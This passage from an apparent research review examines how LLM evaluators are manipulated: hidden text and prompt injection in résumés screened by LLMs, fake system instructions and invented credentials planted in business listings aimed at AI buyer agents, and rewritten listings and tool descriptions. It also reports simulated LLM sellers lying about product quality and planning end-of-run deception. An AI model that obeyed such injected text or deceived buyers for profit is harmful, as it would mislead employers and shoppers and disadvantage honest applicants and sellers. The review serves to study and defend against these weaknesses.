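| One of ten equals | Command | 4.1 (85%) | 2.4 (60%) | 4.5 |
| Strong, mixed pool | Praise | 1.5 (59%) | 0.1 (14%) | 2 |
| Strong, mixed pool | Command | 2.0 (79%) | 1.0 (49%) | 2 |
| Weak, mixed pool | Praise | 3.0 (41%) | 0.0 (7%) | 7 |
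| Weak, mixed pool | Command | 6.5 (93%) | 2.6 (46%) | 7 |

The last column is a calculation that assumes every candidate takes a turn and that, without the extra text, the model ranks all the strong candidates above the weak ones. On average, weak candidates then start in eighth place and can rise seven places, while strong ones start third and can rise only two.

DeepSeek-V3.2 followed the command almost completely. Weak candidates gained 6.5 of the 7 possible places, so someone with five years' experience typically finished first or second, ahead of people with ten. Baxi and colleagues describe such reversals as occasional and conclude that differences in quality limit the effect of injection. That fits the results for praise, which raised weak candidates in only 41% of rounds. But with the command, strong candidates gained less mainly because they started closer to the top.

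The benefit shrank as more candidates added text. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and ten equal candidates, the share of those adding text who moved up approached zero once about eight of the ten did so. This is partly because ten people can't all move up. If eight candidates added a sentence that always worked, they would gain only one place each on average. But about two-thirds of them would still move up, so the sentence also seems to become less effective when most résumés contain it.

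Baxi and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the screener becomes more resilient when manipulation is widespread. But honest candidates might be worse off, because every place an injector gains is one that someone else loses. If one of ten candidates is an injector and gains 4.5 places, the other nine lose half a place each on average. If eight are injectors and gain one place each, the two honest candidates lose four places each on average. The study didn't measure what happened to candidates who added nothing.

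Newer models can have the same weakness. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four of them, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and three often followed instructions in résumés when the screener had no protection. Marking the résumé as material to assess could cut the rate from about 96% to below 6%. But Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed the instructions under one form of marking, while GPT-OSS-120B resisted every attempt with only a warning. As with the exam graders, a result for one model and set-up may not hold for another.

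### Searching real résumés for hidden text

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for hidden text in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. One data set has 83,277 résumés from the company's applicant-matching product, covering July 2024 to November 2025. The other has 113,405 from employers' applicant tracking systems, the software that stores and sorts applications, and goes back to July 2019.

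The researchers built two detectors that look for text software can extract from a PDF but a person reading the page can't see.

- The Hybrid Cascade Detector applies simple rules about the size, colour and visibility of the text. An LLM then reads only the suspicious fragments and decides whether each is an attempt at manipulation or a harmless artefact.
- The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer gives a model that can read images a picture of every page along with the extracted text. The model looks for anything that is in the text but not in the picture.

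Both detectors successfully processed 62,029 résumés from the first data set, and the researchers checked samples of the results by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Manipulation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Visual analyzer only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 86.1% of the cascade's flags and 92.7% of the visual analyzer's were correct. The cascade's false alarms were mostly decorative text and leftovers from file conversion, while the visual analyzer sometimes labeled visible text as hidden. The researchers used the cascade for the full count because it could process all the résumés for about $20, while the visual analyzer would have cost about $2,680.

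The detector flagged 2,030 of the roughly 197,000 résumés, or 1.03%, with similar rates in the two data sets (1.19% and 0.91%). If the false alarm rate was the same throughout, about 280 of the flagged applicants had hidden nothing improper, and the corrected rate is about 0.9%. An employer who automatically rejected every flagged résumé would have turned those 280 people away because of a design choice or a software glitch.

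Zhang and colleagues call their figure of about 1% a conservative lower bound, since the detector may miss some cases. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no hidden text, but a sample that small only rules out hidden text in more than about 3% of unflagged résumés. The true share of applicants who hide text could therefore be nearly 4%.

#### The spike in 2024

In the longer data set, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. It jumped to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the shorter data set, the share also fell, from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025, although the estimated number of flagged résumés kept growing because more people were applying.

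Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the spike and that fear of detection caused the fall. Both explanations are plausible, but the study has no data on what applicants knew or feared. They also write that prevalence has risen noticeably over the past one to two years, but the latest rate in their longer data set was back at its pre-2024 level.

#### Who hides text

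The differences between groups of applicants are modest. In the shorter data set, the rate was 1.26% for people with master's degrees and 1.07% for those with bachelor's degrees. It was 0.56% for people with PhDs, but that represents only seven résumés. The rate was 1.40% for people with 15 to 20 years' experience and about 0.8% for those with more than 20. Entry-level and executive applicants had above-average rates, and managers had the lowest.

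The rate was 1.29% for Asia, 1.23% for Europe and 1.01% for North America. Zhang and colleagues warn that this could reflect differences in job markets or in who applies abroad. Technology had by far the most flagged résumés, mainly because it had so many applicants; its rate was close to average.

A modeller could use these figures to decide which simulated applicants hide text. But they don't show whether the people hiding text were weaker than their competitors for the same job, which is the information Baxi and colleagues' simulation needs most, because years of experience and degrees are only rough guides to quality.

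### Skill lists instead of instructions

Zhang and colleagues divide hidden text into two types. Instruction injection gives the model a command, like the one in Baxi and colleagues' simulation. Data injection adds professional content, such as skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advert. Data injection accounted for 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the shorter data set and 95.7% in the longer one, and lists of skills were the most common kind.

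Hidden instructions were therefore very rare. Multiplying the shares gives about one in 900 résumés in the shorter data set and one in 2,500 in the longer one. About 60% of these instructions combined several known techniques. None was a meaningless-looking string like those researchers produce by optimising text against a particular model.

This difference also affects detection. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose prompt injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. Two found only 7 and 5 of the 100. The third found 87 but flagged so many honest résumés that fewer than 1% of its flags were correct. A text classifier receives the same list of programming languages whether or not the applicant has hidden it.

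#### Whether hidden keywords sway an LLM

The simulation by Baxi and colleagues didn't include hidden skill lists, but an earlier one did. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, hid four types of text in real LinkedIn profiles and had LLMs grade each person as no match, a potential match or a strong match for a job. Hidden keywords were usually the least effective. With GPT-4o mini, they raised the grade in 6.6% of cases, compared with 40% for invented experience and 97.5% for text that falsely relaxed the job's requirements. Some of these increases may be due to chance, since a model's grade can change between runs.

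In ten of the twelve model configurations, keywords succeeded less than a quarter of the time. The exceptions were GPT-5 (82.4%) and GPT-5 mini (93.7%), both with reasoning set to its minimum. With more reasoning, the rate for GPT-5 mini fell to 9.1%. An operator who reduced the reasoning setting to save money could therefore make a screener much easier to manipulate with keywords.

Mu and colleagues also measured how a simple defence affects honest applicants. When they added a line telling the screener to reject anyone who was trying to cheat, the share of unaltered profiles it accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7%, a drop of more than a quarter.

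#### LLMs or older keyword filters

Hidden keywords can't have started as a response to LLM screening, because they were already in about 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés between 2019 and 2023, when employers mostly used keyword searches and conventional parsing software. A search for "Python" finds the word even in white text on a white page, so hidden keywords could already help a résumé match a search.

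Hidden skills may still have an effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that many current systems extract skills and experience into separate fields and filter them before an LLM makes a judgement. A hidden command may be lost at that stage, whereas a hidden skill can go straight into the skills field. This could explain why applicants prefer keywords even though keywords mostly had no effect on Mu and colleagues' LLMs. But an applicant could intend the same list for an LLM, a keyword filter or whatever else the employer uses, and it's impossible to tell which from the résumé alone.

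About 1% of the résumés contain hidden text, and about 0.1% of recent ones contain instructions that make sense only if a language model reads them, so "prompt injection in 1% of résumés" overstates how common it is.

### From 1% of applicants to a pool of 100

Employers rank applicants in groups. Even if only 1% of applicants hide text, a group of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one who does and a 26% chance of including at least two. This assumes that each applicant hides text with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that nobody in a group of n does so is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that exactly one does is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Both are about 37% for 100 applicants and a rate of 1%.

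| Share who inject | Applicants | At least one | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

Most employers with 100 applicants should therefore expect some hidden text, but only about one in ten should expect a hidden instruction. An employer that fills 20 jobs a year, each with 100 applicants, would receive a hidden instruction for about two of them. If its screener followed hidden instructions as readily as DeepSeek-V3.2 did in the simulation, those two applicants would probably be shortlisted.

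Applicants aren't independent, because they share tips and different jobs attract different people. Suppose 2% of applicants to half of all jobs hide text, and no applicants to the other half do. The overall rate is still 1%, but more employers see no cases and more see at least two. The chance of at least one case in a pool of 100 falls to 43%, and the chance of at least two rises to 30%.

The lowest setting in Baxi and colleagues' simulation, one injector among ten, is the closest to current conditions, but it is still ten times the rate that Zhang and colleagues found. At 1%, injectors rarely compete with one another, so anyone whose injected text works gets nearly the full benefit.

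### What the simulations predicted

The simulations showed that a short command can move a weak candidate to the top of some LLM rankings. The hireEZ study couldn't show such an effect because it had no hiring decisions to examine and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live systems. Nobody knows whether any of the 2,030 flagged applicants gained from the hidden text.

But the researchers wrote the simulated applicants' text, so the applicants didn't discover anything themselves. Mu and colleagues also ranked the attacks by strength, which gives almost the opposite order from ranking them by how often they are used. An operator who fixed the strongest attack first would start with hidden changes to the job requirements, which Zhang and colleagues don't list among the main types they found.

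Neither simulation estimates how common manipulation is. Baxi and colleagues varied the number of injectors from one to ten and reported the results at each level, which is a reasonable way to explore an unknown but can't show which level occurs in practice. That figure came from counting real résumés, which required access to a company's private records.

In the simulation, each injector gains less as others join in, so manipulation might limit itself. This probably doesn't explain the fall after 2024, which started when just over 1% of résumés contained hidden text and most injectors had little or no competition from others. Detection, disappointment with the results or a change in who was applying are more likely explanations. Testing them in a simulation would require applicants who choose whether to hide text, see whether they get an interview and then choose again, whereas Baxi and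 colleagues' simulated applicants make no choices.

### What a hidden-text detector misses

Zhang and colleagues' detectors compare what a machine reads with what a person sees, so they miss an applicant who lies in ordinary black type. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), a benchmark and defence for résumé injection, explicitly excludes visible false claims as a problem of truthfulness. Its filters caught 94.4% of planted injections, and every one they missed was visible. The benchmark's screener is a simple program imitating an LLM, so the result is better evidence about the filters than about how a real model would react.

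An applicant can also change the outcome without lying. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) changed the wording and layout of résumés but kept the evidence of competence the same. This reversed 29.6% of pairwise decisions by Llama-3.1-8B and 41.4% of those by Mistral-7B, two small open models. This sensitivity gives applicants a reason to keep rewording until something works, and the result would contain nothing false for a detector to flag.

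An LLM can do the rewording for them. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of those models score them. The nine gave their highest scores to letters from broadly the same models. When the score was based on the letter alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters had the largest advantage, averaging 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Adding the CV reduced the largest average advantage to 0.12. Letters from small models that an applicant could run free on a laptop scored lowest with or without the CV.

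Those differences can decide close cases. Pagan and colleagues simulated pools of 25 stronger and 25 weaker candidates and gave the weaker ones letters written by a model that the screener preferred. In the worst pairing, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the choice of model. Much of the effect came from style, such as how closely a letter matched the job advert and how easy it was to read.

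This is also gaming by the definition used for padded résumés, because it improves the letter without improving the candidate. Many applicants would call it ordinary preparation, and most don't know which model the employer uses. It is also far more common than hiding text. Gartner's survey figures imply that in a pool of 100 applicants, about 20 would have had AI generate text for a résumé or cover letter, and one would have hidden text. Each of the 20 may gain very little, but their combined effect on the shortlist could easily be larger than that of the one applicant who hides text.

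## LLM sellers who can lie about quality under a reputation system

A hidden-text detector can't catch an applicant who lies in visible text, and online marketplaces likewise struggle to catch sellers who lie about their goods. Buyers can't inspect the goods before paying, so marketplaces rely on a reputation system, which collects ratings from past buyers and shows them to new ones. Sellers can game this system by behaving well until their ratings are good and then cheating, or by opening a new account after getting bad ratings.

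Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built a simulated marketplace called TruthMarketTwin to see whether LLM sellers would lie about quality. Ten sellers trade with ten buyers for ten rounds. GPT-4o plays all twenty agents, who remember earlier rounds. Lei and colleagues ran each version of the market five times.

### How the market works

Goods are either high or low quality. The seller knows which, but the buyer finds out only after paying. The platform fixes the prices, so a seller decides only what to make, what to claim and how many items to list. A round has four phases:

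1. Communication: sellers can post messages to one another, if the researchers have switched this on.
2. Listing: each seller has $18 to spend on production, and chooses a true quality and an advertised quality for every item.
3. Purchase: buyers take turns in random order, with $60 each. They see the advertised quality, the price, and how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings the seller has.
4. Feedback: buyers learn the true quality and rate each purchase. The ratings become public only after a delay, so sellers start with no visible record.

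After a certain round, sellers can also re-enter the market with a clean record.

A second version of the market lets sellers offer warrants, which are deposits they stake on their claims. A buyer who gets worse goods than the seller claimed can pay $1 to challenge the warrant and receive the deposit.

### What a lie earns

The seller's profit on one sale is

Π = P(advertised quality) − C(true quality) − δ × E(advertised quality)

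where P is the price, C is the production cost and E is the deposit. δ is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges a warrant and 0 otherwise. A high-quality item costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality item costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The deposit on a claim of high quality is $8.

| Item advertised as high quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
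| True claim, with or without a warrant | 8 − 4 = $4 | 12 − 8 = $4 |
| False claim, no warrant | 8 − 2 = $6 | 4 − 8 = −$4 |
| False claim, warrant challenged | 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2 | 4 − 8 + 8 − 1 = $3 |

If buyers challenge a false warrant with probability p, the seller earns 6 − 8p dollars from it on average. When p is above one quarter, this is less than the $4 the seller would earn by being honest.

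The production budget makes lying even more attractive when there are no warrants. With $18, a seller can make four high-quality items and earn $16 by selling them honestly, or make nine low-quality items and earn $54 if they all sell as high quality. A textbook best responder would therefore lie about every item in every round.

### What the sellers did

GPT-4o's sellers lied much less than that. The table gives average totals for a ten-round run.

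| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low quality sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| False claims as a share of all sales | 12.8% | 3.0% |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

In the ratings-only market, about one in six claims of high quality was false. The number of lies varied widely between runs, averaging 45.8 with a standard deviation of 21.5. Lei and colleagues also report 131.6 false listings per run, or 26% of all listings, for what should be the same market, and they don't explain the difference. The prevalence of lying is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more, even within the simulation.

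The sellers weren't very good at making money either. With ratings only, they averaged about $12 a round, less than the $16 they could have earned by honestly selling only high-quality goods. Their sales accounted for only 64% of their production budgets, compared with 92% in the market with warrants.

Buyers gained $709 more with warrants. Only $127 of that came from fewer false sales, and nearly all the rest came from extra high-quality goods. Sellers told 32 fewer lies, which freed enough money to make about 16 more high-quality items, but they made 149 more. The warrants seem to have worked mainly by getting sellers to produce more, which the theory of deposits doesn't explain.

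It's also doubtful that any seller ever lost a deposit. Sellers made $4 on each honest high-quality sale, $1 on each honest low-quality sale and $6 on each lie, which adds up to exactly the reported profit of $1,625.40 in the warrant market. Any forfeited deposit would have lowered that total. Unless the totals leave out penalties, all 14 lies in an average run went unpunished, either because sellers offered no warrant when they lied or because buyers didn't challenge them.

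These sellers could have avoided the threat of a penalty by not offering a warrant, and their goods would still have sold. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a rational seller in this market would not offer one. So although a threat can work without anyone carrying it out, the drop in lying needs another explanation. The prompt is an obvious candidate, because sellers in the warrant market read extra rules about penalties for misleading claims.

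Lei and colleagues instead conclude that enforcement changes how the sellers reason. The sellers' written reasoning was often about repairing a damaged reputation when there were only ratings, and more about quality and truthful marketing when there were warrants. But the sellers may just have been repeating words from their instructions.

### Ratings that never cost a sale

In every version of the market, buyers bought every item that sellers listed, so a seller's rating had no effect on its sales. The sellers could not have known this in advance, because they were told in their prompt that a higher rating might attract more buyers and that some goods might not sell.

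Lei and colleagues deliberately gave buyers plenty of money so that any difference between the markets would come from the sellers. They plan a follow-up with scarce demand. Until then, the ratings-only market is a weak test of reputation systems, because ratings can't deter sellers from lying if they have no consequences for the sellers.

Buying on trust was reasonable on average. If 82.5% of high-quality claims are true, a buyer can expect to gain 0.825 × 4 − 0.175 × 4 = $2.60 from each. But buyers could have done better by avoiding sellers with poor records. Since GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers, and Lei and colleagues didn't try another model, it's hard to tell whether the sellers would have behaved differently with more selective buyers. In the hiring test by Xie and colleagues, score inflation varied about ninefold depending on the model.

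LLM buyers do turn down some sellers in other simulations. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) has twelve used-car sellers, some controlled by a single dishonest operator that passes off poor cars as better ones. The operator took less than 5% of the revenue when it ran three sellers and 10% to 17% when it ran nine. Its sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers' ratings stayed nearly perfect, although the buyers didn't use this gap systematically.

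Losing sales also seems to change how LLM sellers behave. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), LLM merchants invented product features when they could do so without a penalty, and did so less when complaints reduced their sales. Merely describing the same penalty in the prompt did not have this effect. This makes it less certain that the wording of the warrant rules was enough to make Lei and colleagues' sellers more honest, although the effect in the merchant study varied by model.

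### The last round

A rating protects buyers only while the seller expects to need it. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, found that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than over their whole time on the site. Lei and colleagues give the increase as 44%. Some of these sellers may have stopped trying because they were about to leave. But the study also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, so others may have left because of the bad feedback.

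The prompt for TruthMarketTwin's sellers includes the round number, which reveals exactly when the market will close. In every round, Lei and colleagues asked each seller whether it would switch to low quality to maximise its profit if that round were the last, and every seller answered yes each time.

With ratings only, the ten sellers together made about 48 low-quality items in the first round, then only 10 to 13 in each later round. A false sale is always a low-quality item, so the sellers told at most about 13 lies in the final round, when they could have told 90. The round-by-round figures don't separate honest low-quality sales from false ones, so lying may have increased slightly towards the end. In rounds 8 to 10, the sellers' written reasoning turned more towards deception, as if they planned to cheat before leaving, but there was no clear surge in false sales.

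The large drop after round 1 is the clearest sign of adaptation. The sellers may have been responding to the risk to their ratings, or just to the fact that low-quality goods sold honestly earn only $1 each. With warrants, high-quality output rose steadily across the rounds, from about 32 items to 38. With ratings only, it varied between 13 and 26.

The other interview questions have similar problems. Sellers said they would reset their identity in 63% of answers, but they did so in about 11 of 100 decisions per run. The question told them they had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whether or not this was true. Another question asked whether they would cut prices to build a reputation, though sellers in this market can't cut prices. The answers are mostly evidence of how GPT-4o responds to hypothetical questions, although Lei and colleagues treat them as evidence of intent to manipulate.

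### Sellers under financial pressure

Lei and colleagues then tested whether money troubles would make sellers lie more. At the start of a run, they posted one of three messages in the sellers' chat. The message announced platform costs of 50% to 65% of revenue, price cuts of 18% to 25% by competitors, or a loan payment of $8,400 due in seven days.

| Message | False sales, ratings only | False sales, with warrants | Buyers' gain, ratings only | Buyers' gain, with warrants |
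|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher platform costs | 7.4 | 0.0 | $1,432 | $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | $1,351 | $1,450 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 | $1,447 | $1,565 |

Buyers did better with warrants in all three cases. With ratings alone, sellers told 45.8 lies without pressure but, surprisingly, only about a fifth as many under pressure.

Sellers in the pressure runs could chat with one another, and this may be what made them honest, since it would be odd for the threat of bankruptcy to do so. Lei and colleagues contradict themselves on whether sellers in the original runs could also chat. If they could not, the pressure runs introduced chat and pressure together, and only a run with chat but no alarming message could separate their effects.

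The messages also left prices, costs and budgets in the market unchanged, so the test shows how GPT-4o reacts to reading about hardship. Profit margins never changed in the simulation, although Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest in a price war because it squeezes margins. The 8.0 false sales in the price-war condition have a standard deviation of 7.8 across five runs, so one or two unusual runs could account for most of them.

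### How much of the lying was discovered

Lei and colleagues conclude that LLM sellers exploit reputation systems "without explicit instruction". Nobody told the sellers to deceive anyone, but the prompt gave each seller the sole objective of maximising its total profit and allowed it to advertise any quality regardless of what it made. It also included profit calculations for three kinds of sale, which showed that passing off low quality as high was the most profitable. The list of available actions included re-entering the market to refresh a reputation.

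The sellers therefore only had to decide how often to use an exploit that the researchers had described and permitted. Five in six claims of high quality were still true, which needs explaining given those instructions.

Permission to lie is reasonable in a red-team exercise, but it makes the results a poor forecast of how common lying would be in real marketplaces, which usually forbid false claims and can ban sellers who make them. A modeller could measure the effect of this permission by deleting that line in one set of runs and replacing it with a rule against lying in another. It would also be useful to change the objective from maximum profit to running a successful shop and compare the results. Lei and colleagues report no such tests.

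In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), an LLM salesperson tried to sell a buyer a product with known flaws over three rounds of conversation, and the researchers scored its honesty and salesmanship separately. Steering the model towards honesty generally reduced its sales, and steering it away from honesty increased them. So the amount of lying in a simulation can depend on how the modeller sets up the seller. Asking the seller to be honest may not work reliably, however, since *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* describes that approach as fragile.

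### Checking the simulation against people

Lei and colleagues say their simulation is validated by its agreement with an earlier experiment, in which sellers misrepresented quality when only ratings restrained them and warrants reduced this. That experiment, reported in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025), had 250 human participants, but they were buyers, and Lei and colleagues describe the sellers as LLMs. At best, the agreement shows that LLM sellers treat LLM buyers much as they treat human ones, and it is not evidence of how human sellers behave.

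The sellers may not have been LLMs. The same team's working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), appears to describe the same experiment, with 250 people and 5,208 rounds of sales. Its sellers are seven bots that follow fixed rules. One always makes low-quality goods, and another is honest until the last round. If these were the sellers, the researchers wrote the deception into the experiment, and reproducing it would validate very little.

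The effects on buyers also differed. In the working paper, warranted goods cost 20% more, and buyers had no extra money to spend. They bought 11.4% fewer items and ended up worse off than buyers who had only ratings. TruthMarketTwin's warrants cost buyers nothing extra, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

Some of the human buyers also challenged true claims, hoping for an extra payment, and lost the fee. The simulated buyers' reported gains are inconsistent with their having paid any challenge fees, so GPT-4o apparently never misused the warrant system in this way.

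#### Markets with human sellers

Economists' laboratory markets would make a better comparison, because the sellers were people. In *Product Quality, Consumer Information and "Lemons" in Experimental Markets* (1986), sellers chose the quality of their goods, better goods cost more to make, and buyers learned the quality only after the sale. According to a US Federal Trade Commission report, experiments of this kind produced only poor-quality goods when sellers couldn't get a bad reputation. The need for repeat customers wasn't enough to make sellers supply good quality, but a rule requiring truthful advertising was.

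*The Robustness of Lemons in Experimental Markets* (2022) updated the design to include two levels of quality and let sellers make claims they didn't have to honour, making it quite similar to TruthMarketTwin. Fixed seller identities were again not enough to make the market efficient. In TruthMarketTwin's ratings-only market, 60% of sales were honest and high quality, so GPT-4o may be more honest than people in the same position, but the payoffs and the information available to buyers differ too much between the two studies to be sure. Having people play the sellers under TruthMarketTwin's own rules would show whether it is.

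There is also field evidence that human sellers respond to a signal that is hard to fake. In Bai (2016), some watermelon markets received a sticker label, which sellers often counterfeit, and others received a new laser-cut label. Over a season, sellers with the laser label supplied better melons and made more profit. When the experiment ended, all the markets returned to their earlier practices. TruthMarketTwin has no such final stage, because its warrants stay in place for the whole run.

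Sellers in TruthMarketTwin also can't tamper with ratings, because only buyers who have paid for an item can rate it. Even an unscrupulous seller could never find the exploit used on Amazon, where sellers buy fake reviews. *Misinformation and Mistrust* examines two harms from fake reviews: shoppers get false information about the product, and they lose trust in ratings generally.

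## Sellers who write product descriptions for AI buyers

The sellers in TruthMarketTwin could only label an item high or low quality. Sellers on real sites write their own titles and descriptions, and some of their readers are now AI agents that shop for people. These agents are evaluators because they compare listings and decide which seller gets the sale. Writing to appeal to them is part of generative engine optimisation, which means adapting content so that AI systems pick it, much as websites adapt their pages to rank well in search engines.

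Even moving "waterproof" to the front of a title counts as gaming if the product stays the same.

### One new title among eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop with eight categories of goods, from toothpaste to washing machines, and filled each with eight real Amazon listings. An AI buyer saw a screenshot of the eight products and had to choose one for a typical person. The seller experiment had four steps:

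1. The buyer chose 200 times in each category. The products changed places each time, and everything else stayed the same.
2. The researchers picked one product at random from those that had sold at all.
3. GPT-4.1, acting for that product's seller, received the screenshot, the product's features and the sales figures, and suggested a new title. Its instructions ruled out invented features and irrelevant keywords.
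4. The buyer chose another 200 times, with the new title and the same sequence of layouts.

Reusing the layouts matters because position alone has a large effect on which product the AI picks. The researchers estimate that if Claude Sonnet 4 picks a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would pick the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

| Buyer | Average gain in market share | Largest gains |
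|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 points | Toilet paper 15.4, phone cover 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 points | Mousepad 21.8, office lamp 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 points | Phone cover 23.6, toothpaste 9.0 |

The new title made no statistically significant difference in 18 of the 24 combinations of buyer and category. If each buyer's average is a simple mean over the eight categories, two products account for most or all of the gain for every buyer. The other six products gained an average of about 1.2 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer and lost an average of about half a point with Claude Sonnet 4. A seller who orders a rewrite therefore has perhaps a one-in-four chance of a large gain and otherwise gets very little.

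The change can be small, as it was for the mousepad. The old title started with "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and put "non-slip" and "waterproof" later. The new one moved both forward and added "Large". In its notes, GPT-4.1 had recommended a size label "if true". The pad measures 23.6 by 13.7 inches, so "large" is defensible, but the original seller hadn't made that judgement.

GPT-4.1 wrote that title after seeing what GPT-4.1 buyers had bought. The title gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so wording that suits one buyer may do little for another. A listing's success also may not last. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, one fitness watch lost 25.1 points of market share although its listing had not changed.

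Allouah and colleagues let one seller rewrite its title once, so the test doesn't show what would happen if all eight sellers in a category rewrote theirs.

### Fake awards and fast replies

Sellers can also have agents that talk to the buyers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which LLMs act for both customers and businesses. The customer's agent searches for businesses and asks them questions. The businesses' agents answer and send order proposals, and the customer's agent pays for one. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants or contractors, and the larger markets have 100 customers and 300 businesses.

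Each customer wants certain items and one or two extras, such as parking. The customer's gain is V × F − P, where V is the value of having the whole request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets the whole request and 0 if it doesn't. V is twice the average price, so a meal that costs $15 on average is worth $30 to the customer. A customer who wants parking and pays $13 for the meal gains $17 if the restaurant has parking and loses $13 if it doesn't.

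To test how easily businesses could mislead the buyers, the researchers wrote five kinds of manipulation into business descriptions:

- Authority: false credentials, such as a mention in the Michelin guide.
- Social proof: invented reviews and a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers.
- Loss aversion: warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants.
- Basic prompt injection: a fake system instruction to always choose this restaurant.
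- Strong prompt injection: a fake emergency alert reporting that health inspectors had closed one rival and the FBI was investigating others.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all five tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the manipulative business when it used prompt injection. The two small models were also especially vulnerable to false credentials and invented popularity. Another small model, Qwen3-14B, rarely paid a manipulative business, but it rarely completed any payment at all, so a buyer can look secure in this kind of test because it fails to make purchases.

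#### The advantage of replying first

The largest bias came from the order in which proposals arrived, not from the descriptions. Buyers accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage at 10 to 30 times and warn that businesses would gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell. The multiple is rough because the acceptance rate for third proposals, which it divides by, is close to zero. It was also smaller in at least one case, at 4.5 for GPT-4.1, which chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

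It is less certain than the headline suggests that speed beats quality. In a companion test of search position, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals were identical too, a buyer lost nothing by taking the first one, and the result shows only that buyers stop looking early. There is indirect evidence that stopping early can leave buyers worse off. When the researchers lengthened the list of search results from 3 businesses to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a bias towards early offers, many of them poor, contributed to the fall.

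A business that replies within a second without improving its food is exploiting a weakness in the buyer. The businesses in this market could not have discovered this tactic, because the agents didn't learn from earlier sales. The researchers found the weakness by looking for it, and their simulation can't show whether businesses would start competing to reply first.

### Real tools and sellers who want to be chosen

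Research and programming agents often pay for software tools that fetch data for them. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) built markets from ten tools for Amazon data and ten for Instagram data, all from an online store called Apify. Because the tools are real, the researchers could check what each one does by running it on 30 products or accounts and recording which of 12 fields, such as price or star rating, it returned. This gave them 360 questions per platform and a record of which tools could answer each one.

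The best Amazon tool answers 92% of the questions. Four of the ten answer none, including a database of sellers' contact details. The market then runs in rounds:

1. A buyer agent gets one question and the ten descriptions, each at most 300 characters long and listed in random order. It picks a tool without seeing ratings or vendors' names, and it knows that all the tools cost the same.
2. After all 360 questions, each tool's seller agent sees every description and how often buyers chose each tool. It also has a sample of its own tool's output.
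3. The seller can rewrite its description or keep it.

The first round used the real vendors' descriptions, and 19 rounds of rewriting followed. The sellers' assigned objective was to be selected more often in the next round, and their instructions didn't mention exaggeration or honesty. Five models were tested as sellers, and all ten sellers in a market used the same model. The buyers were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both programming agents.

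#### Two checks on every claim

Tang and colleagues measure honesty by checking whether a seller's sample output contains the fields its description promises, and accuracy by checking whether the tool returns those fields for at least half the products. Suppose the sample contains a price and a star rating, and the description promises a price, a rating and a sales rank. The sales rank claim is unsupported, because the seller could see that its sample didn't contain one. If the tool returns ratings for only 10 of the 30 products, the rating claim is inaccurate, but the seller couldn't have known that from one sample.

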